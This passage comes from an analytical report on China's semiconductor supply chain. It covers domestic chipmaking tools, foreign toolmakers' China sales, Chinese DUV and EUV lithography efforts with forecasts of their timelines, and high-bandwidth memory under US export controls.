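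After the controls took effect, Chinese suppliers also gained repair work. Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China, so Naura developed replacements for their electrostatic chucks, the parts that hold a wafer in place. Such work gives a toolmaker a paying customer and experience in a working fab.

Beijing now also requires chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment for new capacity will be Chinese, according to Reuters. The rule is unpublished, and companies learn of it when they apply for approval to build or expand a fab. Authorities usually reject applications that fall short, although they are more lenient with advanced lines that need tools China can't yet supply. One source said the eventual aim was 100 percent. The rule affects tools that foreign companies can still sell legally, so it is pushing chipmakers to replace more foreign equipment than the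 export controls require.

Beijing can also influence many of these purchases as an owner of the buyers. The House committee found that state-owned companies provided 69 percent of the five largest foreign toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024.

China was putting public money into its chip industry long before the current controls. The first two phases of the Big Fund, in 2014 and 2019, raised about $52 billion for the chip industry as a whole. A third phase in 2024 added 344 billion yuan, about $48 billion, with a stronger focus on equipment. The House committee cites an estimate of $73 billion in direct state funding for the industry between 2014 and 2021. The Big Fund invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

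Rising sales have paid for more research. AMEC spent 30 percent of its revenue on research and development in 2025, and Naura increased its research spending by 47 percent, according to Quartr's *NAURA Technology Group (002371) H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026). But Naura's net profit fell slightly that year, and its gross margin dropped from 43 to 40 percent.

*China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by between 14 and 49 percent in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their margins. An analyst at the investment bank Needham told Nikkei Asia that Chinese firms may be undercutting each other's prices. Price wars leave them less money to develop the harder tools. In March 2026, industry leaders, including the heads of Naura and YMTC, called the sector "small,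 fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

### Foreign toolmakers' sales in China

Foreign toolmakers sold more to China after the 2022 controls than before. The figures cover ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, except in 2025, when they cover only the three American companies. The 2022 figures are calculated from growth rates the House committee gives.

| Fiscal year | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
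|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $23 billion | About 25% |
| 2024 | $38 billion | 39% |
| 2025 (US firms only) | Nearly $19 billion | More than 30% at each firm |

China also provided more than 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue in fiscal 2025.

American export statistics understate these sales. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell by 34 percent in 2025, to about $2 billion. But American firms have moved much of their production to Southeast Asia, and China imported $5.7 billion of equipment from Singapore and $3.4 billion from Malaysia that year. Allen calculates that the three American companies' sales to China were 1.1 times recorded US exports in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024.

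Controls on particular customers hurt American suppliers, but allied firms took some of the business. Between 2022 and 2024, the American companies' sales to Chinese firms already on US restriction lists fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to such firms more than tripled, to about $4.2 billion.

Part of the boom was stockpiling. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and the Dutch deposition company ASM said that Chinese customers were struggling to absorb everything they had bought. China's share of ASML's machine sales has since fallen from 41 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2026. The value of those sales has fallen less steeply than the share, because demand elsewhere is booming. SEMI (2026), the industry association, reported that worldwide equipment sales in the third quarter were 45 percent higher than a year earlier. If machines make up three-quarters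 of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, its machine sales to China will be about €6.6 billion, compared with €8.9 billion in 2024.

### Two readings from CSIS

Shivakumar and colleagues conclude that the controls mainly sped up China's adoption of its own equipment. For decades, Beijing had pressed companies to buy Chinese tools, with disappointing results. The controls gave those companies their own reason to do so and aligned customers' demand with what Chinese suppliers were developing. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* adds that Chinese fabs are replacing American tools with Japanese and European ones as well as Chinese ones.

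Allen argues that replacing foreign tools was already official policy and that China's toolmakers were growing rapidly before the controls. He accepts that the controls made Beijing and Chinese companies more interested in domestic tools, but they also took away American parts and expertise. China came to dominate solar-cell equipment without being pushed by export controls, so he thinks the difficulty of the technology explains China's progress better than the controls do.

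Allen wrote in November 2024, and his estimates of the domestic share, 9.6 or 15 percent, are for 2023. Much of the increase came later, which strengthens the case that the controls sped up adoption. But Beijing's purchasing rule also contributed, and it is hard to know whether officials would have imposed it without the controls.

The House committee agrees that Chinese toolmakers need customers and feedback from working fabs, but concludes that a much broader ban is needed. It says partial controls let Chinese toolmakers replace a few tools at a time in fabs that otherwise run on good foreign equipment. A broader ban would force China to replace everything at once and leave its toolmakers with fewer working fabs to learn in. As with the MATCH Act, the case for a broad ban is stronger for lithography and inspection than for etching and cleaning, where Chinese suppliers are already competitive.

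### Foreign parts inside Chinese tools

Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. The critical ones, according to McGuire, include vacuum pumps, radio-frequency generators, gas- and chemical-delivery units, optics and precision stages. In an etcher, the pumps empty the chamber, the delivery unit meters in the gases, and the generator turns them into plasma. Outsiders can't tell exactly which of these parts Naura, AMEC and Piotech still import.

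Washington has blocked American parts for most major Chinese toolmakers, but Japan and European countries still let their companies sell most components. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that suppliers there can replace many of the American parts. Naura and AMEC both grew by more than 30 percent in 2025, after Washington's December 2024 listings, so losing American parts did not stop the industry from expanding, though stockpiles may have helped. Naura attributed its lower margin partly to the cost of upgrading components.

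Chinese toolmakers would find it much harder to cope if they also lost Japanese and European parts, which could happen for some components under the MATCH Act. The loss could delay new tools and leave fabs short of spares for the Chinese tools they already own. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker told Nikkei Asia that every foreign component now has a Chinese version, but that it may be less durable and reliable. Switching to Chinese parts would therefore probably cause more breakdowns and lower yields, especially on advanced lines, where small changes in the plasma or gas flow matter most. Toolmakers would also have to test the new parts with each customer before using them in production.

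## Chinese lithography machines and the forecasts of their arrival

Chinese toolmakers are much further behind in lithography than in etching or cleaning. In 2026 a state-owned company began making immersion DUV machines in small numbers. These machines are roughly comparable to those ASML sold around 2009 and contain many imported parts. China's prototype EUV machine has produced light but no working chips. Forecasts of when China will make or use its own immersion machines on a large scale range from 2028 to 2038. Most forecasters don't expect a commercially useful Chinese EUV machine before the second half of the 2030s.

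### SMEE's long struggle to sell a machine

Before immersion, the industry shortened the wavelength of its light in steps, from i-line machines (365 nm) to krypton fluoride machines (KrF, 248 nm) and then argon fluoride machines (ArF, 193 nm). Immersion machines also use ArF light. All of these except i-line machines count as DUV.

For two decades China relied mainly on Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (published with The Substrate in June 2026), a state programme hired SMEE to build an ArF machine, but the effort fell well short. The government started a second effort in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE sold about $50 million worth of KrF machines, then dropped them because customers lost interest. It built a prototype ArF machine for 90 nm chips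 in 2011 but never achieved steady sales. The only machines it has sold consistently are i-line ones, mostly for packaging, where the patterns are much coarser than on the chip itself.

Chinese fabs didn't trust SMEE's machines. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested the domestic machines, and that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine".

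SMEE has also been working on a 28 nm immersion machine, the SSA800. In December 2023 one of its shareholders announced online that the machine was a success, then deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry gave SMEE a contract for a machine with "800" in its model number, which set off new rumours. But Tom's Hardware reports that the contract, worth about $16 million, was for a KrF machine with 110 nm resolution. The contract is better evidence than the rumours of what SMEE could reliably build at the end of 2025.

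### Immersion machines from Yuliangsheng and Aishengna

Yuliangsheng, a younger company founded in 2022, moved faster. It belongs to SiCarrier, an equipment maker with close ties to Huawei. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm immersion machine, which the newspaper compared with ASML's NXT:1950i from around 2009. Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to fabs by the end of 2025, and the plan was to use them in production from 2027.

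On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started producing immersion machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and the first machines would go to SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. The next day Potkin of Reuters, citing one unnamed source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state-owned shareholders set it up in August 2023 with about $1 billion in registered capital, and it has no website. According to the source, Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It also shares an address with Yuliangsheng, so its machine was probably developed from the one SMIC was already testing.

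DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says Aishengna had delivered its first five machines by 30 July, while Potkin described the deliveries as still to come. Either way, the fabs must test the machines before relying on them. Aishengna has not published how many wafers its machine exposes per hour or how accurately it aligns one layer with the next. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

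ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year, so five machines is very few by comparison. But Nikon, the only other established supplier, sold 11 in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. If Aishengna delivers 20 machines in 2027, it could overtake Nikon.

Even 25 machines could print a lot of AI chips if they were accurate and reliable enough. If each one exposed 1,500 wafers a day, half the rate assumed earlier for an ASML machine, and each advanced wafer needed 40 exposures, together they could handle about 28,000 wafers a month. That is nearly three times as many as in the earlier example of SMIC making Ascends. Accuracy and reliability are therefore bigger obstacles than the number of machines. A machine that can print 28 nm chips may still misplace too many cuts to make 7 nm ones.

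Many of the critical parts come from Japan, according to Tom's Hardware, and late deliveries are what limited production to about five machines in 2026. It's not publicly known which parts these are, but Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* explains where Chinese suppliers are weak:

- **Lasers.** Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent have more than 80 percent of the market for ArF lasers. The Chinese company RSLaser has a prototype for 90 and 65 nm machines, which is not good enough for 28 nm immersion.
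- **Optics.** ASML has bought its projection optics only from the German firm Zeiss since 1983, and no Chinese supplier is known to make comparable ones.
- **Tracks.** These separate machines coat the wafer with photoresist and develop the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron makes about 90 percent of them. China's Kingsemi has reached the 28 nm class.
- **Photoresist.** Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the kind that immersion machines need. The chairman of one of them, Xuzhou B&C, says mass production of China's core advanced resists is five years away.

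A fab that switches from ASML to Aishengna becomes less dependent on the Netherlands but may still depend on Japan. The chokepoint for foreign governments would move from complete machines to parts and materials, which are easier to stockpile and harder to trace.

### The EUV prototype and its light source

EUV machines are far harder to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. ASML's machines make the light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV. Even the best mirrors each absorb about 30 percent of the light that reaches them, so less than 3 percent remains after ten. A commercial machine therefore needs a very powerful source.

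China finished a prototype EUV lithography machine in a secret Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. It had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

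Former ASML engineers built the machine, some of them working under false names. Reuters' sources said building it would have been nearly impossible without them. The team took parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble parts from lithography machines and try to rebuild them, with a camera filming each desk. The optics are the weakest point because the project has struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's.

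Other Chinese groups are working on the light source. In October 2026, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded two years earlier, showed a source that it said produced more than 15 watts and used 90 percent Chinese components. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026), and its production machines now use sources of about 600 watts. If the rest of the machine were identical, a 15-watt source would take 40 times as long as a 600-watt one to expose the same pattern. A team at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, according to Tom's Hardware.

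Langdao uses a 1,000-watt laser and says it turns more than 2 percent of that power into useful EUV light. Producing 600 watts of EUV light would take a 30,000-watt laser at 2 percent efficiency, but only about 11,000 watts at 5.5 percent, which Tom's Hardware gives as roughly the commercial requirement. Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, has reached 3.42 percent with a Chinese team. The light source must also run reliably for long periods, and Langdao lists just over 100 hours of continuous operation. Langdao's figures come from its own specifications, and EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) notes that the unit on display may not have been the model they describe.

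Staff at the exhibition estimated that the light source was three to five years from mass production. A complete machine would also need mirrors, a vacuum system and stages that move the wafer with extreme precision. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said a South Korean company could make its own light source for inspection equipment sound just as impressive, but that this would mean little for commercial chipmaking. Ahn suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the controls are pointless. Another South Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-funded projects also need results to show. These motives give less reason to doubt the Shenzhen machine, because China kept it secret.

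### Adding ASML's development times to Chinese dates

The AI Futures Project and The Substrate forecast when Chinese machines will be in large-scale commercial use, which is a much harder milestone than a working prototype. To count, immersion DUV machines must be able to make 7 nm chips, and EUV machines must be able to make chips at 5 nm or better.

The forecast uses two methods. The first starts from the date China began developing a technology and adds the time the world industry needed to develop it. The second matches China's best machine to an old ASML machine, then adds the time ASML and its customers needed to get from that machine to the goal.

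| Machine and method | Development abroad | Years | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, whole industry, early | First DUV research machine (Nikon, 1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion DUV, whole industry, late | ASML's first KrF machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
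| Immersion DUV, matched machine, early | ASML's 2007 machines to its 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di (2015) | 8 | Yuliangsheng's test machine, 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, matched machine, late | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Yuliangsheng's test machine, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, whole industry, early | American EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
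| EUV, whole industry, late | Same | 23 | Huawei and others step up their work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, matched machine, early | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, matched machine, late | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The midpoint for immersion DUV is about 2035 by both methods. For EUV, the midpoints are about 2041 and 2038, respectively. The AI Futures Project treats these dates as base rates, starting points to adjust using other evidence.

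The ranges understate the uncertainty because they depend on which dates the forecasters chose to compare. ASML shipped its first ArF machine in 1998, twenty years before TSMC's 7 nm chips. Adding twenty years to the date of SMEE's 2011 ArF prototype gives 2031, earlier than any of the forecast's dates for immersion DUV. The forecasters didn't use this pairing because SMEE's machine never sold. If Yuliangsheng's test machine was closer to ASML's first immersion machine of 2004, which came fourteen years before TSMC's 7 nm chips, the same method gives 2039.

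The method also assumes that China will move at ASML's pace, but neither Chinese company has. SMEE was much slower. Twenty-three years after its founding, it was winning contracts for KrF machines, a type ASML first sold in 1991. Yuliangsheng, which was much faster, had a 28 nm machine in testing three years after its founding, while the world industry took 19 years to get from the first DUV research machine to ASML's 2007 level.

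ASML's history is probably a better guide to how long China will take to develop EUV than immersion DUV. Chipmakers wanted EUV years before it worked, so the long delay reflects how hard it was to develop. Immersion machines improved alongside the chips they printed, and nobody was ready to make a 7 nm chip in 2009 even with a perfect machine. SMIC already has a 7 nm process and needs only a domestic machine to replace ASML's. A Chinese immersion machine could therefore reach 7 nm production faster than ASML's did.

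### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

Chinese engineers know which approach to EUV succeeded, so they can skip xenon, which ASML tried as the fuel for its light source before switching to tin. They can learn from published research, former ASML staff and the DUV machines China already owns. Stolen information may also help. Hackers from China have repeatedly targeted ASML, and in 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of taking trade secrets.

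Money is less of a problem for China than it was for ASML, whose suppliers needed a business case before they invested in parts for a machine that might never work. China's suppliers have state funding and know that EUV is possible. They can also expect more orders. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, while ASML's early customers bought only tens.

AI could speed up the research. EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write it. In the coming years, better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run others faster. But engineers will still have to make mirrors, keep a light source running for months and expose real wafers, so AI can't speed up every part of the work equally. The AI Futures Project calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty and leaves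 it out of the base rates. If, for example, AI doubled the speed of development from 2030, the immersion forecast would move from 2035 to the middle of 2032, and the later EUV forecast from 2041 to the middle of 2035.

China's weaknesses matter more after the prototype stage. ASML improved its EUV machines by working so closely with TSMC that a TSMC manager called them "one team". TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML to keep the work going. Chinese chipmakers have less experience developing new processes, so when a wafer fails, they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step was at fault. Their low yields on advanced chips also leave them fewer good wafers for testing, and export controls on etching, deposition and inspection tools limit the advanced lines they could test on.

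China's suppliers are another weakness. Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers led the world before they started work on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, and a single lagging part could delay the whole machine.

Most of China's advantages help it build a first machine. Salvaged parts and what retired ASML engineers remember can be enough for one prototype, but not for a hundred machines that run day and night. This may explain how Yuliangsheng got so far in three years, and it's a reason not to expect the next stage to go as fast. State money and AI are exceptions, since they could help at every stage.

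Some researchers hope to avoid ASML's method of making EUV light. A Tsinghua University project would use a particle accelerator instead, but it would need a ring 100 to 150 metres around and is still at the research stage.

### Other forecasts

The investment bank UBS looked at Chinese patents for light sources and lasers. It concluded that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, fifteen years before the mass production of EUV machines, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. UBS doesn't expect a viable Chinese alternative to ASML's EUV machines within ten years. Adding fifteen years to 2026 gives 2041, the same as the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's first EUV method. This match supports the 2041 estimate only modestly, because both calculations rely on ASML's history. Patents may also miss a secret programme's best work.

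UBS is much more optimistic about China's immersion machines and expects high-volume manufacturing between 2028 and 2031. TNW's account of the forecast doesn't mention 7 nm, so this may be an easier goal than the AI Futures Project's. China could make dozens of machines a year that are good enough for 28 nm chips and still need ASML's machines to make its AI accelerators.

In a March 2026 podcast interview, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis gave the boldest forecast. He thought China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030 and might make about 100 that year, though he called the number "a shot in the dark". He counted a machine as fully domestic only if it used no Japanese lenses or stages, but he didn't say which node it would have to print.

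Patel also expects working EUV machines by 2030, but not many of them. He said ASML took five to seven years to get from a working machine to mass production, a stage he called "production hell". Adding that to 2030 puts mass production in 2035 to 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's earliest EUV date. The two forecasts differ much more on immersion DUV.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has estimated China's lag without giving a date for when it will end. In 2024 he said the EUV ban would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. He gave the same range in November 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). If both estimates are right, China has been advancing about as fast as the leaders. *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026) reported in September that a Zeiss manager put the gap in the most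 advanced equipment at about 15 years.

Both companies know the technology better than any outside forecaster, but they also have a commercial interest in the answer. Fouquet argues that keeping China a reasonable distance behind works better than cutting it off. His approach would also let ASML keep selling there. The immersion machines ASML sells to China use a platform from 2015, and he says the company has gone through eight generations of technology since then.

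| Forecaster | Made in | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources close to the Shenzhen project | December 2025 | – | First working chips by 2030 |
| Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | Working by 2030, but few machines |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm use in 2032–2038 | Large-scale 5 nm use in 2037–2044 |
| UBS | 2026 | High-volume manufacturing in 2028–2031 | Not before about 2036 |
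| South Korean experts | October 2026 | – | Probably not before 2036 |

Much of the disagreement among forecasts comes from wording. Forecasters on the site Metaculus are predicting when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, and a single prototype might be enough to resolve the question. The term "pre-commercial" is just as vague, since it could describe ASML's EUV machines at any time from 2006 to 2019.

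The most optimistic claims have a poor record. Chinese media reported in March 2025 that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it. Sceptics' forecasts have clearly failed less often, partly because many of their deadlines have not yet arrived.

### The 2019 claim about 90 nm

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), a CSET paper, makes the well-known sceptical claim that, without certain foreign equipment, Chinese chipmaking would "eventually become limited to, at best, the 90 nm node". SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips three years later, which can make the claim look badly wrong.

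But Khan's claim assumed that China would lose access to advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and to advanced etching, deposition and inspection tools from the United States and Japan. Neither has fully happened, and SMIC made its 7 nm chips on imported machines. Khan also wrote "eventually", which matters because a fab can keep using its foreign tools for years after a ban.

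Khan chose 90 nm because SMEE was developing a machine for that node, but noted that there was little evidence it worked reliably. McGuire still put the limit for a fab with only Chinese tools at 90 nm in 2025. If SMIC or Hua Hong starts mass-producing 28 nm chips on Aishengna's machines, that limit will be out of date, at least while Japan keeps supplying the parts.

Khan also thought China very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry by the end of 2029. That forecast is still on track, but it would be only narrowly right if China makes 100 machines a year in 2030, as Patel forecasts. Khan saw China's lack of practical know-how as the main obstacle and said it was unclear how quickly a concerted effort could overcome it. China has since recruited former ASML engineers to gain that know-how.

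### What the July 2026 news changes

ASML's shares fell more than 8 percent at one point on the day The Information published its report. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted the news with the AI Futures Project's forecast from barely a month earlier and suggested that analysts had dismissed China too soon.

The forecast was about large-scale production of 7 nm chips, so the news does not refute it. Aishengna is delivering a handful of machines for testing, and they print 28 nm-class features in a single exposure. Tom's Hardware reports that they can also reach 7 nm through multipatterning, but nobody has published results from a fab. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, said in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) that it is very difficult to build machines this complex that can run around the clock for a whole year.

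The AI Futures Project had also allowed for most of this progress. It knew about Yuliangsheng's test machine and expected a product similar to ASML's NXT:1950i in 2027. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009, six years before its 7 nm-capable machine and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. At the same pace, a similar Chinese product in 2027 would lead to a 7 nm-capable machine in 2033 and 7 nm production in 2036. If Aishengna matched the NXT:1950i in 2026, those dates would move to 2032 and 2035.

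The news may justify a slightly bigger change than that. Chinese fabs' reluctance to use domestic machines was one of the main reasons to expect slow progress, and three large chipmakers are now due to test them. Merging the Yuliangsheng and SMEE teams should also reduce duplicated work. Bringing the forecast forward by a year or two seems reasonable, but the news is weak evidence for 7 nm production in the 2020s.

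Sales figures alone won't show how much fabs rely on Aishengna's machines, because fabs may buy them to win approval under Beijing's rule on domestic equipment and then use them very little. The number of wafers the machines expose each month, their yield and how often they break down would be better evidence. It would also help to know whether Aishengna delivers anything close to 20 machines in 2027 and how many of the critical parts still come from Japan.

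A 7 nm chip has some coarse layers that a 28 nm-class machine could print. SMIC could use Aishengna's machines for those layers and save its ASML machines for the finest ones. This would increase China's output of AI chips years before China had a machine that met the AI Futures Project's definition. A report that SMIC uses Chinese lithography machines in 7 nm production would therefore be important, but the forecast would be wrong only if the machines were printing the finest, multipatterned layers in large volumes before 2032.

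Goals proposed for China's five-year plan, which runs to 2030, could provide an earlier test of these forecasts. Leading Chinese academics and executives, including some from Naura and YMTC, have called for a dependable domestic supply chain for 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm and a trial 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment. If China meets these goals on time, large-scale 7 nm production could follow in the early 2030s, near the start of the AI Futures Project's range. If Chinese machines are still making only 28 nm chips in 2030, Patel's forecast will look too optimistic and 2035 may be too early.

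The first EUV milestone to watch for is a wafer exposed by the Shenzhen machine. After that, the project needs a domestic supply of mirrors and a light source of several hundred watts that runs for months. ASML took ten years to get from its first full prototype in 2010 to TSMC's 5 nm production. At the same pace, 5 nm production would come in 2038 if the Shenzhen team has a comparable machine by the government's target of 2028, or in 2040 if it takes until 2030.

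## High-bandwidth memory

The United States first restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, five years after China lost access to EUV machines. By the time exporters had to comply, Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks, which postponed most of the effect until 2026. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is only now starting limited production of HBM3E, which SK Hynix has mass-produced since 2024. At the end of 2026, memory limits China's output of AI accelerators more than logic chips do.

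### Why accelerators wait for memory

Ordinary memory, or DRAM, sits on a circuit board some distance from the processor, and relatively few wires connect the two. To make HBM, manufacturers grind DRAM wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, etch tiny holes through the silicon and fill them with copper. These vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, let them stack eight or twelve memory dies on a base die that communicates with the processor. The stack sits right beside the processor, so there is room for far more wires. A standard HBM3E stack has 1,024 data lines that each carry about 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Notebookcheck, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes a second. It holds 24 GB with eight memory dies and 36 GB with twelve.

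Processors have improved much faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. That rate gives about eightfold growth in a decade, compared with nearly 130-fold for 16-bit calculation speed.

Memory bandwidth can limit how fast an accelerator generates text. Suppose a language model has 70 billion parameters and each takes up one byte. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the accelerator must read all 70 GB from memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, so it can give a single user at most 57 tokens a second. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second, which limits it to 23. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 950DT, at 1 petaflop, could do the arithmetic for about 7,000 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units would therefore sit idle more than 99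 percent of the time when serving one user.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at the same time, so that reading the parameters once produces a token for each user. But the chip must also store and read data about each user's conversation, and no user gets a faster answer.

### The control and the stockpile

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send China any HBM with bandwidth above 2 GB a second per square millimetre. Every stack in production at the time exceeded that threshold. The rule also covers stacks made abroad with American technology, and the bureau presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies. The stated aim was to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

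The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters had until 31 December to comply. American officials had been signalling the control for nine months, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung alone supplied China with 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them in that final month. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for 1.6 million chips.

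In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of the year. They thought Huawei then could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million.

The stockpile lasted longer than they expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of it, or 10.4 million stacks. It estimates that Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, including losses in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI thinks smuggled memory took the place of some of the stockpile in 2025, leaving enough for another 150,000 910Cs, and it expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

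Huawei also found a way to do without HBM. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 output, probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. Patel and colleagues had considered doing without HBM but thought slower memory was unsuitable for running AI models at scale.

Their forecast for Chinese-made HBM has held up better. They expected enough of it in 2026 to build 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI now estimates there will be enough for about 240,000 950DTs. The match is partly a coincidence, because Epoch AI assumes a version of the 950DT that needs only four stacks of HBM.

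Smuggling appears to have been a smaller source of memory. The control applies to loose stacks, while finished accelerators fall under other rules. Grunewald and Akula describe reports that several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped by September 2025. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate includes enough smuggled HBM for 80,000 950DTs, but Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative. According to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, which suggests that China lacks a good substitute.

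### CXMT's progress

CXMT started in 2016, mostly with money from the city of Hefei. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) describes how CXMT licensed patents from the bankrupt German memory maker Qimonda and recruited former Qimonda, Micron and Samsung engineers. The company lost money for nearly a decade before its first annual profit in 2025. It is now the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 10 percent of global revenue.

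CXMT has had more trouble with HBM. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered samples of HBM3 to Huawei and planned to mass-produce it in 2026. But in early 2026 CXMT was still making HBM2, which South Korean firms had first produced in 2016. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* passed on a South Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production that year.

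In June, Wang and colleagues estimated that 35 percent of CXMT's HBM3 memory dies worked and that 70 percent of stacks survived assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. They thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E. On 31 August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities.

In late October, Reuters cited sources who put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. One source expected limited production to begin within two months. In testing, the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. As of 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record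 year as Huawei ships HBM*).

The table compares Chinese memory with what SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron were selling at the time. It gives rough lags in years, measured from when South Korean firms began producing each generation (2016 for HBM2, 2022 for HBM3 and 2024 for HBM3E). The generations, from oldest to newest, are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

| Date | Chinese memory | Leading makers | Lag |
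|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | CXMT's HBM2 | HBM3E | 3 generations, up to 10 years |
| Late 2026 | CXMT's HBM3E (limited production) | HBM3E and HBM4 | By name, 1 generation and 2 to 3 years; by performance, nearer 2 generations and 4 years |
| Late 2026 | Huawei's memory for the 950DT | HBM3E and HBM4 | 1 to 2 generations, 2 to 4 years |
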